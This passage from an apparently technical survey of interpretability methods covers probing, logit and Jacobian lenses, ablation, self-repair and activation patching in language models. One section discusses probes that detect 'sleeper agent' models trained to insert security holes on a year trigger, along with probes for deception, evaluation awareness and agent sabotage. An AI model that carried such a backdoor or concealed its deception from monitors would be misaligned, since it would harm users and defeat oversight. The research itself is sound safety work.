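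On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5 percent on the real tags and 91.9 percent on the random ones. The code lengths differed much more clearly, at 96 and 515 kilobits. On the layer below, the same kind of probe scored higher on the random tags (96.3 against 93.7 percent), but the code was still shorter for the real ones (173 against 302 kilobits). Accuracy alone would suggest that this layer represents arbitrary tags better than parts of speech.

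These results are a good reason to prefer simple probes. If the activations preserve the whole input, a large enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them, and there are proofs that sufficiently flexible maps can make even a random network appear to carry out a chosen algorithm. But a linear probe can miss a property that the model represents nonlinearly, so its failure doesn't show that the information is absent.

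### Probes for sleeper agents

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic produced one of the best-known results with such a simple probe. They studied "sleeper agents", models that the company had trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gives 2024. They wanted to detect this switch without using any examples of it.

They ran the model on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no" and then by "yes", and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation at the final token of a middle layer. They then projected the last token of each test prompt onto this direction, before the model had written any code. The projections separated prompts that triggered the backdoor from those that didn't with an AUROC of 99.3 percent, although neither question-answer pair mentions the year or programming. When the question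 wasn't about code, the projection hardly changed with the year, so the direction did more than detect "2024". In a model without the backdoor, the same procedure did not separate the prompts.

But other directions worked almost as well. Contrast pairs built from unrelated questions with an obvious true answer reached up to 98.7 percent, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 percent. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one, so the random directions' success suggests that the two groups of prompts lay extremely far apart. Consistent with this, the difference between safe and unsafe coding prompts was the largest source of variation in the middle-layer activations. The Anthropic team warned that the backdoor training may have produced this large signal, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might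 not have it. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) likewise suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test.

### Transfer to new settings

A harder test applies a probe to data that differ from its training data in a known way. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) did this with probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell an evaluation from real use. Researchers often train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, which also differ in layout. An earlier study, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), compared its probes with random directions and with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens. Neither comparison would show whether a probe was responding to a multiple-choice layout.

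Devbunova had a language model rewrite real user messages as benchmark questions, and used the opening lines of a benchmark's dialogues as informal test prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts that two linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as tests.

| Prompts | Probe trained on benchmark questions and chats only | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
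| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User messages | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The first probe had learned to recognise the layout of user messages, so it classified almost none of them as tests when the rewriting made them sound academic without changing their layout.

It is less clear that the second probe detects evaluation awareness. Devbunova tested it on new prompts from the same four sources, so it may have learned to recognise the sources. The labels also record where a prompt came from, not whether the model represents it as a test. For example, the first line of a benchmark dialogue may contain no hint of a test, and a user's message with four answer options may well look like a test.

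Probes for deception have a similar problem. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained five probes on identical answers placed under instructions to be honest or to deceive. Three of the probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on new examples of this kind, but the best score on two other datasets combined was 0.722. In one of those datasets, only the instructions differed, as in training, and most probes stayed above 0.95. In the other, which consisted of role-playing scenarios, the answers differed too, and no probe exceeded 0.706.

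This pattern suggests that the probes were detecting the instruction to lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested this more directly by inserting responses that made no claim and so could not be lies. Probes could still tell the two instructions apart. Transfer to a new topic is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects lying. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history, but the paper concedes that the probe may have learned the template that all the lies shared.

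*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) points to one reason for such failures. When there are fewer training examples than dimensions, many directions fit the training data, and a probe that is nearly perfect on that data can do worse than chance on other data. More varied data may help. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on a dataset of about 153,000 rows and used them to monitor AI agents for sabotage. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after sabotage began than a separate language model did when used as a monitor. The size of the probed model may also matter. A probe from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems, scored 0.964 on the same role-playing scenarios, but in a model with 70 billion weights.

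### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

A probe can only find what its trainer thought to label. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's own unembedding matrix W_U to the residual stream at layer ℓ:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

Here norm is the model's final normalisation step. The result is the prediction the model would make if it skipped all later layers. For example, given the sequence A B C A B, C might enter the top 20 predicted tokens halfway through the model and rank first only at the end.

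The method assumes that a middle layer represents a concept along the same direction that the unembedding uses at the end. This is plausible in late layers, since each layer only adds to the residual stream, but it is often wrong in earlier ones. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), previous work found the readings unreliable in early layers and useless for some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

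Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, insert a matrix J_ℓ that corrects for this:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The Jacobian ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t measures how much each entry of the final vector at position t′ changes after a tiny change to each entry of the layer-ℓ vector at position t. Gurnee and colleagues compute J_ℓ by averaging this Jacobian over positions t, over t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 text excerpts. Averaging keeps the model's general tendency to turn an activation into a word and removes most of what is particular to one prompt. Because the average includes later positions, the lens can show words that the model isn't about to say next. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix.

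An older correction, the tuned lens, uses a map for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction. It tends to skip the intermediate steps. On a prompt whose answer, "red", depends on identifying Mars, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38 percent of the model's depth onwards, while the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" through the layers. The logit lens also gave "Mars", but before 58 percent of the depth it produced only word fragments.

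In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens works between about 38 and 92 percent of the model's depth. Readings from later layers mostly show the next token. Readings from earlier layers are mostly noise, either because these layers contain nothing the model could put into words or because the averaged matrix is a poor approximation so far from the output. The lens also has only one vector per token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and some readings make no sense.

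### Checking the lens by intervention

A lens can display a sensible word without having found a direction that the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8, and the lens displayed "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then swapped the amounts of the activation that lay along the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", leaving the rest unchanged, and the model answered 6, the number of legs on an ant.

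On 50 prompts of this kind, the exchange produced the intended answer in 70 percent of trials in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Exchanging the animals took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in the model than exchanging the answers. This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" vector already contains some "8", since both exchanges should then work at the same depth. The Jacobian lens also compares well with the other lenses, as removing its vectors changed the model's output about twice as much as removing those of the logit or tuned lens.

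A vector that passes such a test may still matter in one task and not in another. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens in every task. When they replaced it with "French", the model named French as the language of the passage, and Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in that language. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text.

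The same team also analysed difference-of-means probes for unspoken steps such as "spider". They split each probe direction into a combination of 25 lens vectors, which typically accounted for 10 to 15 percent of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping only the lens part redirected the answer on 61 percent of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder redirected it on 28 percent, and on only 6 percent when the researchers held the lens part fixed. Most of a probe's direction can therefore have little to do with how the model reaches its answer.

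### Descriptions of activations in words

Single words convey little about how concepts relate, so some researchers have language models describe activations in sentences. Barez and colleagues review two approaches. Patchscopes copies an activation into a new prompt that asks the model to describe the activation's content. LatentQA trains a model on activations paired with questions and answers about them. In one training example, the prompt that produced the activations asks for a reply with "a brief sense of triumphant hubris", and the correct answer mentions self-assured victory.

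In that example, the describing model could recover the request from the activation and paraphrase it without detecting anything about how the first model processed it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) checked whether a model could answer the same questions from the original text alone. For some tasks, the activations seemed to add nothing. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found this problem to be severe and common in existing systems.

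Anyone who can read the user's objection could easily guess that "the model is about to give in to the user". A better test would use two models that read the same conversation, one of which gives in while the other keeps its answer, because a description reconstructed from the text alone would be the same for both.

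## Removal: ablating heads, neurons and directions

To test whether a model depends on information that a probe has found, a researcher can remove the part that carries it and run the model again. This method, called ablation, can support claims from the third rung of Huang's ladder upwards. But something has to replace the removed part, even if only zeros, and the choice of replacement can affect the result.

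### How to remove a head, a neuron or a direction

An attention block computes one vector zₕ per head, puts these vectors side by side and multiplies the long vector by an output matrix. Each head meets only its own rows Wₕ of that matrix, so the block's output is the sum of the terms zₕWₕ. To ablate head k, a researcher replaces zₖ with a reference value c, as *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) sets out:

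output = c Wₖ + (sum of zₕWₕ over all other heads)

Setting c = 0 removes the head's term. Ablating a neuron replaces its activation gₖ with c, so the neuron adds cwₖ to the residual stream instead of gₖwₖ.

To remove a direction v of length one from an activation vector h, the researcher subtracts the part of h that lies along v:

h′ = h − (h · v) v

If h = (2, 1, 2) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), then h · v = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and removing the component along v gives h′ = (2, 1, 2) − (1.2, 1.6, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 2). The new vector has no component along v, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Everything at right angles to v is unchanged, including any other copy of the same information.

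The researcher also has to choose at which token positions to ablate. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ablates heads at every position, because a head's output at an early position can affect the answer through a head in a later layer. Ablating only at the last position would leave that route intact.

A full ablation lets later heads change where they attend. The pattern-preserving version that Olsson and colleagues used prevents this by running the model once to record all attention weights, then again with the head removed and those weights held fixed. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) reports similar results from both methods, although the results should differ for a previous-token head.

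### What to put in place of the removed part

Suppose a neuron's activation is 8 when the user objects and 6 when the user doesn't. Only the difference of 2 carries information about the objection. Setting the activation to zero also removes the 6 units present in both cases, which later layers may use for other purposes. Replacing it with the average over equal numbers of both kinds of prompt gives 7, and replacing it with the value from a prompt without an objection gives 6.

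| Method | Replacement | What it removes | How it can create an unfamiliar state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything the part adds | Later layers lose a constant they have always received |
| Mean | The part's average over a reference set | Variation within that set | The average may be a value that never occurs |
| Resampled | The part's value on another input | The link to the current input | The value is real but may not fit the rest of the stream |
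| Uniform attention | Equal weights on all positions so far | The head's choice of positions | The head copies a blend of all earlier tokens |

Zero ablation has the weakest justification. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) repeats an older objection that zero is an arbitrary value, and prefers mean and resampled values because they keep the model closer to its usual activations. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation so disruptive that a reduced model had to keep more components to perform well. Zero ablation can still suit coarser questions. For example, *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses it to test whether benchmark scores depend on certain heads at all, and treats a large drop in score only as evidence that the model needs those heads under complete removal.

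What mean ablation removes depends on the reference set. If every prompt in the set contains an objection, the average carries that signal too, and the ablation leaves it in place. Token position also matters, so *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) averages over 20,000 samples separately for each position. It doesn't ablate the start-of-text marker, which is the same for every input and often serves as an attention sink. The mean fails for a neuron that is either off or strongly on. If its activation is either 0 or 10, it may never take the mean value of 5. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes using the most common value instead.

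Resampled values avoid this problem but are noisy, because each one carries content from its donor prompt. Researchers usually average the results over many donors to reduce this noise.

Uniform attention removes a head's attention pattern but leaves its OV matrix in place. Position i gives weight 1/i to each of the first i positions, and the OV matrix still copies from them. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) tested this in a small ten-layer model without MLPs that continues partly corrupted number sequences. Giving four, six or all eight heads of one layer uniform attention left accuracy close to normal. However, the reported accuracy is an average over layers, so it could hide a single layer that matters, and the other nine layers kept their normal attention. The exact replacement pattern may matter little, since *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*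 (2025) got the same result with equal weights as with each head's average attention pattern.

### An audit of head ablation

It is easy to ablate a head incorrectly. Huang found that an existing program zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention block's output *after* the output matrix had mixed all the heads together. Each entry of that slice contains contributions from every head, so the program removed part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. The correct place to zero a head is just before the output matrix, where each head still has its own slice.

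Huang compared the two versions on GPT-2 small. The model had to complete a repeated sequence of four random words, and Huang measured each head's effect as the drop in the log-probability of the right word when that head was removed. Across the 144 heads, the effects from the two versions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057) and the five most important heads were entirely different, but nothing in the faulty version's output would have revealed the mistake.

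Log-probability can also show harm from an ablation that accuracy would miss. GPT-2 small got 99.5 percent of the copying problems right and none of the arithmetic problems that Huang used for comparison. Its accuracy on arithmetic was already zero, so no ablation could have lowered it. On copying, removing a head might lower the probability of the right word from 0.9 to 0.5 without changing the model's answer.

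To avoid picking heads that looked important by luck, Huang selected the top five on one half of the copying problems and measured their effects on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and another 1,000 with the same number of heads from each layer as the selected five. The average drop was 0.029 nats for the random heads and 0.051 for the layer-matched heads. None of the 2,000 sets reached 0.412.

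The layer-matched sets are the more demanding control because four of the selected heads are in the first two layers, where damage can affect everything that follows. Control heads should also match the selected heads in output size. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* shows mathematically that, under idealised conditions, the harm from zeroing a head is proportional to the average squared size of its output, so a head with a large output would look important whatever it computes.

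To test whether the five heads matter specifically for copying, Huang subtracted their effect on arithmetic from their effect on copying. The difference was inconclusive on GPT-2 small, and it shrank from 0.139 nats with 200 problems per task to 0.056 nats in a rerun with 500. Huang had committed to reporting the rerun whatever it showed. The heads passed the test on DistilGPT2, a smaller model of the same family.

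| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on copying / arithmetic | 99.5% / 0% | 90.0% / 0% |
| Correlation of faulty and correct ablation | 0.057 | 0.001 |
| Effect of selected heads on copying (nats) | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Effect of random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Effect of layer-matched heads | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Extra effect on copying over arithmetic, selected heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
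| The same, random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| p-value for that difference | 0.078 (larger run: 0.274) | 0.001 |

Arithmetic is a poor comparison task for these models because they can't do it. A task they do well would show more clearly how specific the effects are. Huang also used only zero ablation, so some of the effects may come from putting the model in an unfamiliar state.

### Content-sensitive heads and partial removal

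Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, used ablation to investigate why language models make the same mistakes as people in everyday reasoning. For example, people and models are both better at working out where Chicago is after someone turns around than where a painting is, although the problem is the same. Studdiford and Lupyan looked for heads whose activity affected the answer when the irrelevant content changed (a painting became a mountain) and heads whose activity affected it when the relevant relation changed (north became south). They then zeroed increasing numbers of each kind in gemma-4-12b and measured how well the model's answers still correlated with human accuracy.

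Removing even a few content-sensitive heads weakened the correlation. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads weakened it less than removing random heads did. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the model resembles people because of its content-sensitive heads, and they found the same pattern across 15 models.

The random heads in this experiment came from anywhere in the model, whereas the content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers. Removing the content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did. Some of the lost resemblance to people could therefore come from general damage, and a layer-matched control like Huang's would help rule this out.

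Removing attention heads can change a model's behaviour much more than scaling their outputs. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested both on jailbreaks, prompts that wrap a harmful request in text designed to make the model comply. Multiplying the outputs of selected heads by 0.5, 1.5 or 2, or shifting their attention scores, changed the rate of compliance little and inconsistently, even for heads that mattered when removed. Zeroing the top-ranked heads reduced compliance much more and left responses to harmless requests nearly unchanged.

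Partial scaling therefore cannot substitute for removal, possibly because compliance is a yes-or-no outcome that a moderate shift in the logits may not change. Measuring the logits as well would show whether this is the reason or whether later layers respond nonlinearly.

### Self-repair

A deeper problem with ablation is that removing one component changes what the others do. Researchers first noticed this in a GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences with a name, where "backup" heads partly replaced the removed ones. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports the same effect in a model with 7 billion weights, on prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played.

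One study compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit. The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let all later layers recompute. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, which is unexpected because removing a layer should also disrupt whatever depends on it.

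When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, later layers compensated. Attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than before, and some late MLPs that normally push the top answer's logit down pushed it down less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the removed direct effect accounted for 92 percent of the variance in the response. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be the cause, though researchers had previously suspected it.

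Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads and ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, even for a single head. Sometimes there was almost none, and sometimes removing the head raised the right token's logit.

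Part of the effect involves no other head or neuron. The final normalisation step divides the stream by a factor S that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the new factor S′ is smaller and every remaining contribution counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

In an invented example, if the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2 percent change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this mechanism makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect. The mechanism also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head mattered most, S exceeded S′ 91 percent of the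 time with resampled values, 99 percent with mean values and 100 percent with zeros.

Another part of the repair comes from later neurons that offset the head's effect. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few such neurons often accounted for much of the repair, but they differed between prompts. For one head, no single neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16 percent of the tokens studied.

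### Does the model respond to damage?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that later parts of the intact model already oppose a part in proportion to its signal, and that ablating the part just releases this opposition. On this account, nothing switches on when the part is missing, although the word "repair" suggests that something does.

They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for over half of the verdict. They then set these neurons to a range of values v and expressed each as a dose:

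λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on a statement and on its opposite, and Δ is its activation on the opposite minus its activation on the statement. Setting λ = 1 leaves the model intact, λ = 0 removes the neuron's information about the verdict, and λ = −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the opposite statement.

This scale shows a serious flaw in zero ablation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart, so m = 4. For the true statement, Δ = −4, so setting the neuron to zero gives λ = 2 × 4 / (−4) = −2. For the false statement, Δ = 4, so setting it to zero gives λ = +2. Zeroing the neuron therefore doubles its signal in both cases instead of removing it, and also reverses the signal for the true statement.

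Ahmad and colleagues found that the contributions of later parts changed roughly in a straight line between λ = 1 and λ = −1. If these parts switched on only after damage, their contributions should have stayed flat and then risen. Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 responded reliably to the dose, and 52 of these worked against the verdict neurons. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at two doses in between fairly well (R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model). This is good evidence against a sudden switch, although other smooth curves might fit too. The study covers a single task, and the directions were chosen because their outputs promote or suppress words about truth, so the share that works against the verdict neurons may be lower elsewhere.

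*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found a more mixed pattern. After ten heads that retrieve information were removed from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker suppression by other heads and 0.51 from parts that now gave the answer more support. The two accounts may be compatible, because some of the opponents that Ahmad and colleagues studied also became supporters once the signal was reversed strongly enough. The paper also found compensation when the heads' weights were only stored with less precision, so compensation doesn't require complete removal.

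### What a null result means

If removing a head doesn't change how often a model gives in when asked "are you sure?", the head may be unused. It is also possible that later parts compensated for the removal, that other heads carry the same signal, or that the rate of giving in is too coarse to show a change in the logits. McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important parts are more likely to be robust to ablation, which would make null results most misleading for those parts.

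A researcher can check whether later heads and MLPs compensate for an ablated head by comparing their direct effects before and after the ablation. If some of these effects changed, ablating the components responsible together with the original head shows how much they compensated. Replacing the head's output with mean or resampled values, or freezing the normalisation factor at its original value, limits the part of the effect that comes from rescaling.

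Ablation is still useful despite self-repair. The repair is usually incomplete, and Rushing and Nanda point out that a few parts matter far more than the rest, so even a much reduced effect often identifies them. They also observed informally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. Ablation is most likely to mislead when parts are of middling importance, or when compensation differs between the parts being compared.

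### Knowledge neurons

The best-known claim based on removing neurons concerns facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, an older model that fills in blanks in sentences. They looked for neurons responsible for completing, say, "The capital of Ireland is ..." with "Dublin". Each neuron got the score

score = g ∫₀¹ P′(αg) dα

where g is the neuron's activation, P is the probability of the right answer as a function of that activation, and P′ is its slope. They kept the neurons that scored highly across several phrasings of the same fact, about four per fact. Setting these to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by about 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by about 31 percent. Neurons chosen only for high activation had little effect.

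The first result is largely expected, because the score used to select the neurons already measures the effect of ablating each one. The score integrates the slope of P as the neuron's activation goes from 0 to g, so it equals P(g) − P(0), which is exactly the drop in P from zeroing that neuron. The experiment also shows that the effects hold across phrasings and when several neurons are changed together.

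Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) challenged the interpretation in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* They applied the same method to grammar, such as the choice between "this" and "these" before a noun, and found neurons for that as well. Suppressing these neurons shifted the probabilities, but usually not enough to change which word the model preferred. The method finds neurons that influence a particular word, whether or not a fact is involved. They also tested a related method that edits facts in MLP weights, and the edits often failed to carry over when the question was reversed or used a synonym. They conclude that the patterns stored in MLP weights are complex but don't amount to knowledge.

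### Amnesic probing

Removing a direction is a direct way to test whether a model uses what a probe detects. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) introduced this test in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe on BERT's activations to detect a property such as part of speech, then projected out the directions the probe relied on. They trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the process until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how much worse BERT had become at predicting words.

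The repetition is necessary because removing one direction rarely removes all the information about a property. In the earlier example, the third entry of h′ = (0.8, −0.6, 2) could still contain the same information. But repeated removal also does more damage. Some properties required removing hundreds of BERT's 768 dimensions, which would harm the model whatever information they contained. Elazar and colleagues therefore removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

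The main finding was that a probe's accuracy in detecting a property didn't predict how much the model depended on that property. Removing part-of-speech information hurt word prediction far more than the random control did. Removing information about where phrases begin and end hardly hurt it, although probes could detect that information well.

Removing a random direction is a weak control when the ablation being tested removes only one direction. In a space of d dimensions, a random direction accounts for on average 1/d of a vector's squared length, so with 4,000 dimensions, removing it changes almost nothing. A direction found by a probe or a difference of means may account for much more, and removing it could disturb the model simply because the change is large. A fairer control is a direction that is unrelated to the property but accounts for about as much of the activations' variance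 as the direction being tested.

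## Replacement: patching activations from one run into another

Ablation can show that a model needs a head, but it reveals little about which information the head supplies. Activation patching tests this by replacing a part's activation on one prompt with its activation on another. If the prompts differ in only one respect, any change in the output must come from that difference. Vig and colleagues published a method in 2020 that scored the causal importance of neurons and heads. Mueller and colleagues credit it with making this kind of analysis popular.

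### One patch, step by step

The right answer to the opening question is (D), helium. In the corrupted prompt, the user suggests (B), hydrogen. The clean prompt replaces this suggestion with a neutral remark of the same number of tokens, so that every position in one run has a counterpart in the other.

1. Run the clean prompt and store all activations. The logit difference between D and B is 4.
2. Run the corrupted prompt. The logit difference is −2.
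3. Run the corrupted prompt again. When the computation reaches the head under study, overwrite its output with the stored clean output and let all later layers recompute. The logit difference is now 1.
4. Calculate how much of the gap the patch closed:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 0.5

The head's clean output restores half of the lost preference for helium and makes the logit difference positive again, so the model now prefers D to B. A negative recovery means the patch pushed the model further from the clean run, and a value above 1 means it overshot. The recoveries of different heads don't have to add up to 1, because the effect of one head can depend on another. The fraction is unreliable when the two runs barely differ. With logit differences of 0.1 and 0, a random fluctuation of 0.1 would count as full recovery.

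Patching can't detect anything the two prompts have in common. Both prompts here ask for a letter, so a head that makes the model answer with a letter has nearly the same output in both runs. Patching it changes almost nothing, even if the model couldn't answer without it.

### Clean into corrupted, or corrupted into clean

The example puts a clean activation into a corrupted run, which tests whether that activation is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour. The reverse, putting a corrupted activation into a clean run, tests whether the clean activation is *necessary*. Suppose a behaviour depends on two heads and a researcher patches one of them.

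| Patch | The model needs both heads | Either head is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Clean activation into corrupted run | No recovery | Full recovery |
| Corrupted activation into clean run | Behaviour lost | No change |

Each kind of patch misses one of the two arrangements completely, so a researcher who doesn't know how the heads combine should run both.

*HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the second kind of patch and calls a component dispensable if the change is negligible. A negligible change isn't enough to establish this, for the reason given in the right-hand column and because self-repair can also hide an effect. The paper uses such methods to decide which heads of a small Qwen model should keep full attention and which can switch to a kind that needs less compute. With seven of every eight heads switched, the model handled long texts about as well as a design that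 replaced three in four whole layers. But both designs were trained further after the switch, so the result doesn't show that the original model could do without the replaced heads.

### Path patching and attribution patching

An ordinary patch measures a head's effect through every later part of the model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to find out which later part matters. Path patching restricts the change to one route, from a sending head to a receiver, which can be the final residual stream or the query, key or value input of another head.

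1. Record the activations on both prompts.
2. Run the original prompt with the sender's output replaced by its output on the other prompt. Freeze all other heads at their original values, but let the MLPs recompute.
3. Save the input that the receiver gets in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, change only the receiver's input to the saved value, and let everything after it recompute.

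The change in logit difference is then the sender's effect through that receiver. "Direct" is used loosely here, because the route may pass through MLPs. The method also takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and three possible inputs per receiver make about 28,500 routes, even without distinguishing between token positions. Researchers therefore usually start at the output and trace back only from the heads that matter.

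Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, cuts the cost with a linear approximation:

effect ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂m/∂a

Here a is an activation, m is the logit difference, and the gradient ∂m/∂a is computed on the corrupted run. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every head, neuron and position, whereas ordinary patching needs a separate run for each.

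The approximation is good for small changes but can be very poor for large ones, particularly when they pass through a softmax. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and the patch raises the score of one, relative to the other, from −5 to 5. That position's attention weight rises from 0.007 to 0.993. The slope at −5 is only 0.0066, so the linear estimate of the increase is 0.066, a fifteenth of the true value. A follow-up, *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), reduces this error by recomputing the attention weights exactly. Positive and negative effects can also cancel in the estimate. Attribution patching is therefore best for listing candidates to test with real patches, though a part missing from the list may still matter.

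### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known result of path patching concerns unfinished sentences like "After Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3 percent of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 percent for the same model, probably because it counted an answer as correct only when the right name scored higher than every other token, not just the other name.

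The second prompt keeps the same grammar but replaces the names with three unrelated ones. No name occurs twice, so nothing indicates who receives the drink.

The researchers started at the output and worked backwards. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 directly raised the logit of "Mary" and, on average, gave "Mary" 59 percent of their attention. To check that these heads copy what they attend to, the researchers passed the vectors of many names through each head's OV matrix and the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

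The researchers next asked why these heads attend to "Mary" and not to "John". By patching paths into the heads' queries, they found four earlier heads, in layers 7 and 8, that influence where the later heads attend. Patching the paths from these four heads made the later heads attend more to the first "John". The four heads mostly attend to the second "John", where even earlier heads have added information that the name is a repeat. The full circuit has 26 heads. They are numbered here by layer and head, starting from zero.

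| Role | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Send the same signal, found through the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the last position and turn attention away from "John" |
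| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over when the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads could work by passing on the name "John" or by passing on where it first occurred. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with other names, with the two names' positions swapped, or with both changes. The results fit a simple sum:

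logit difference ≈ 2.31 · position + 0.99 · name

"Position" is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one. "Name" is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the swapped name. When both signals were reversed, the measured value fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The heads therefore mainly transmit a location. An attention map couldn't have shown this, and neither could an ablation, because removing a head removes both signals.

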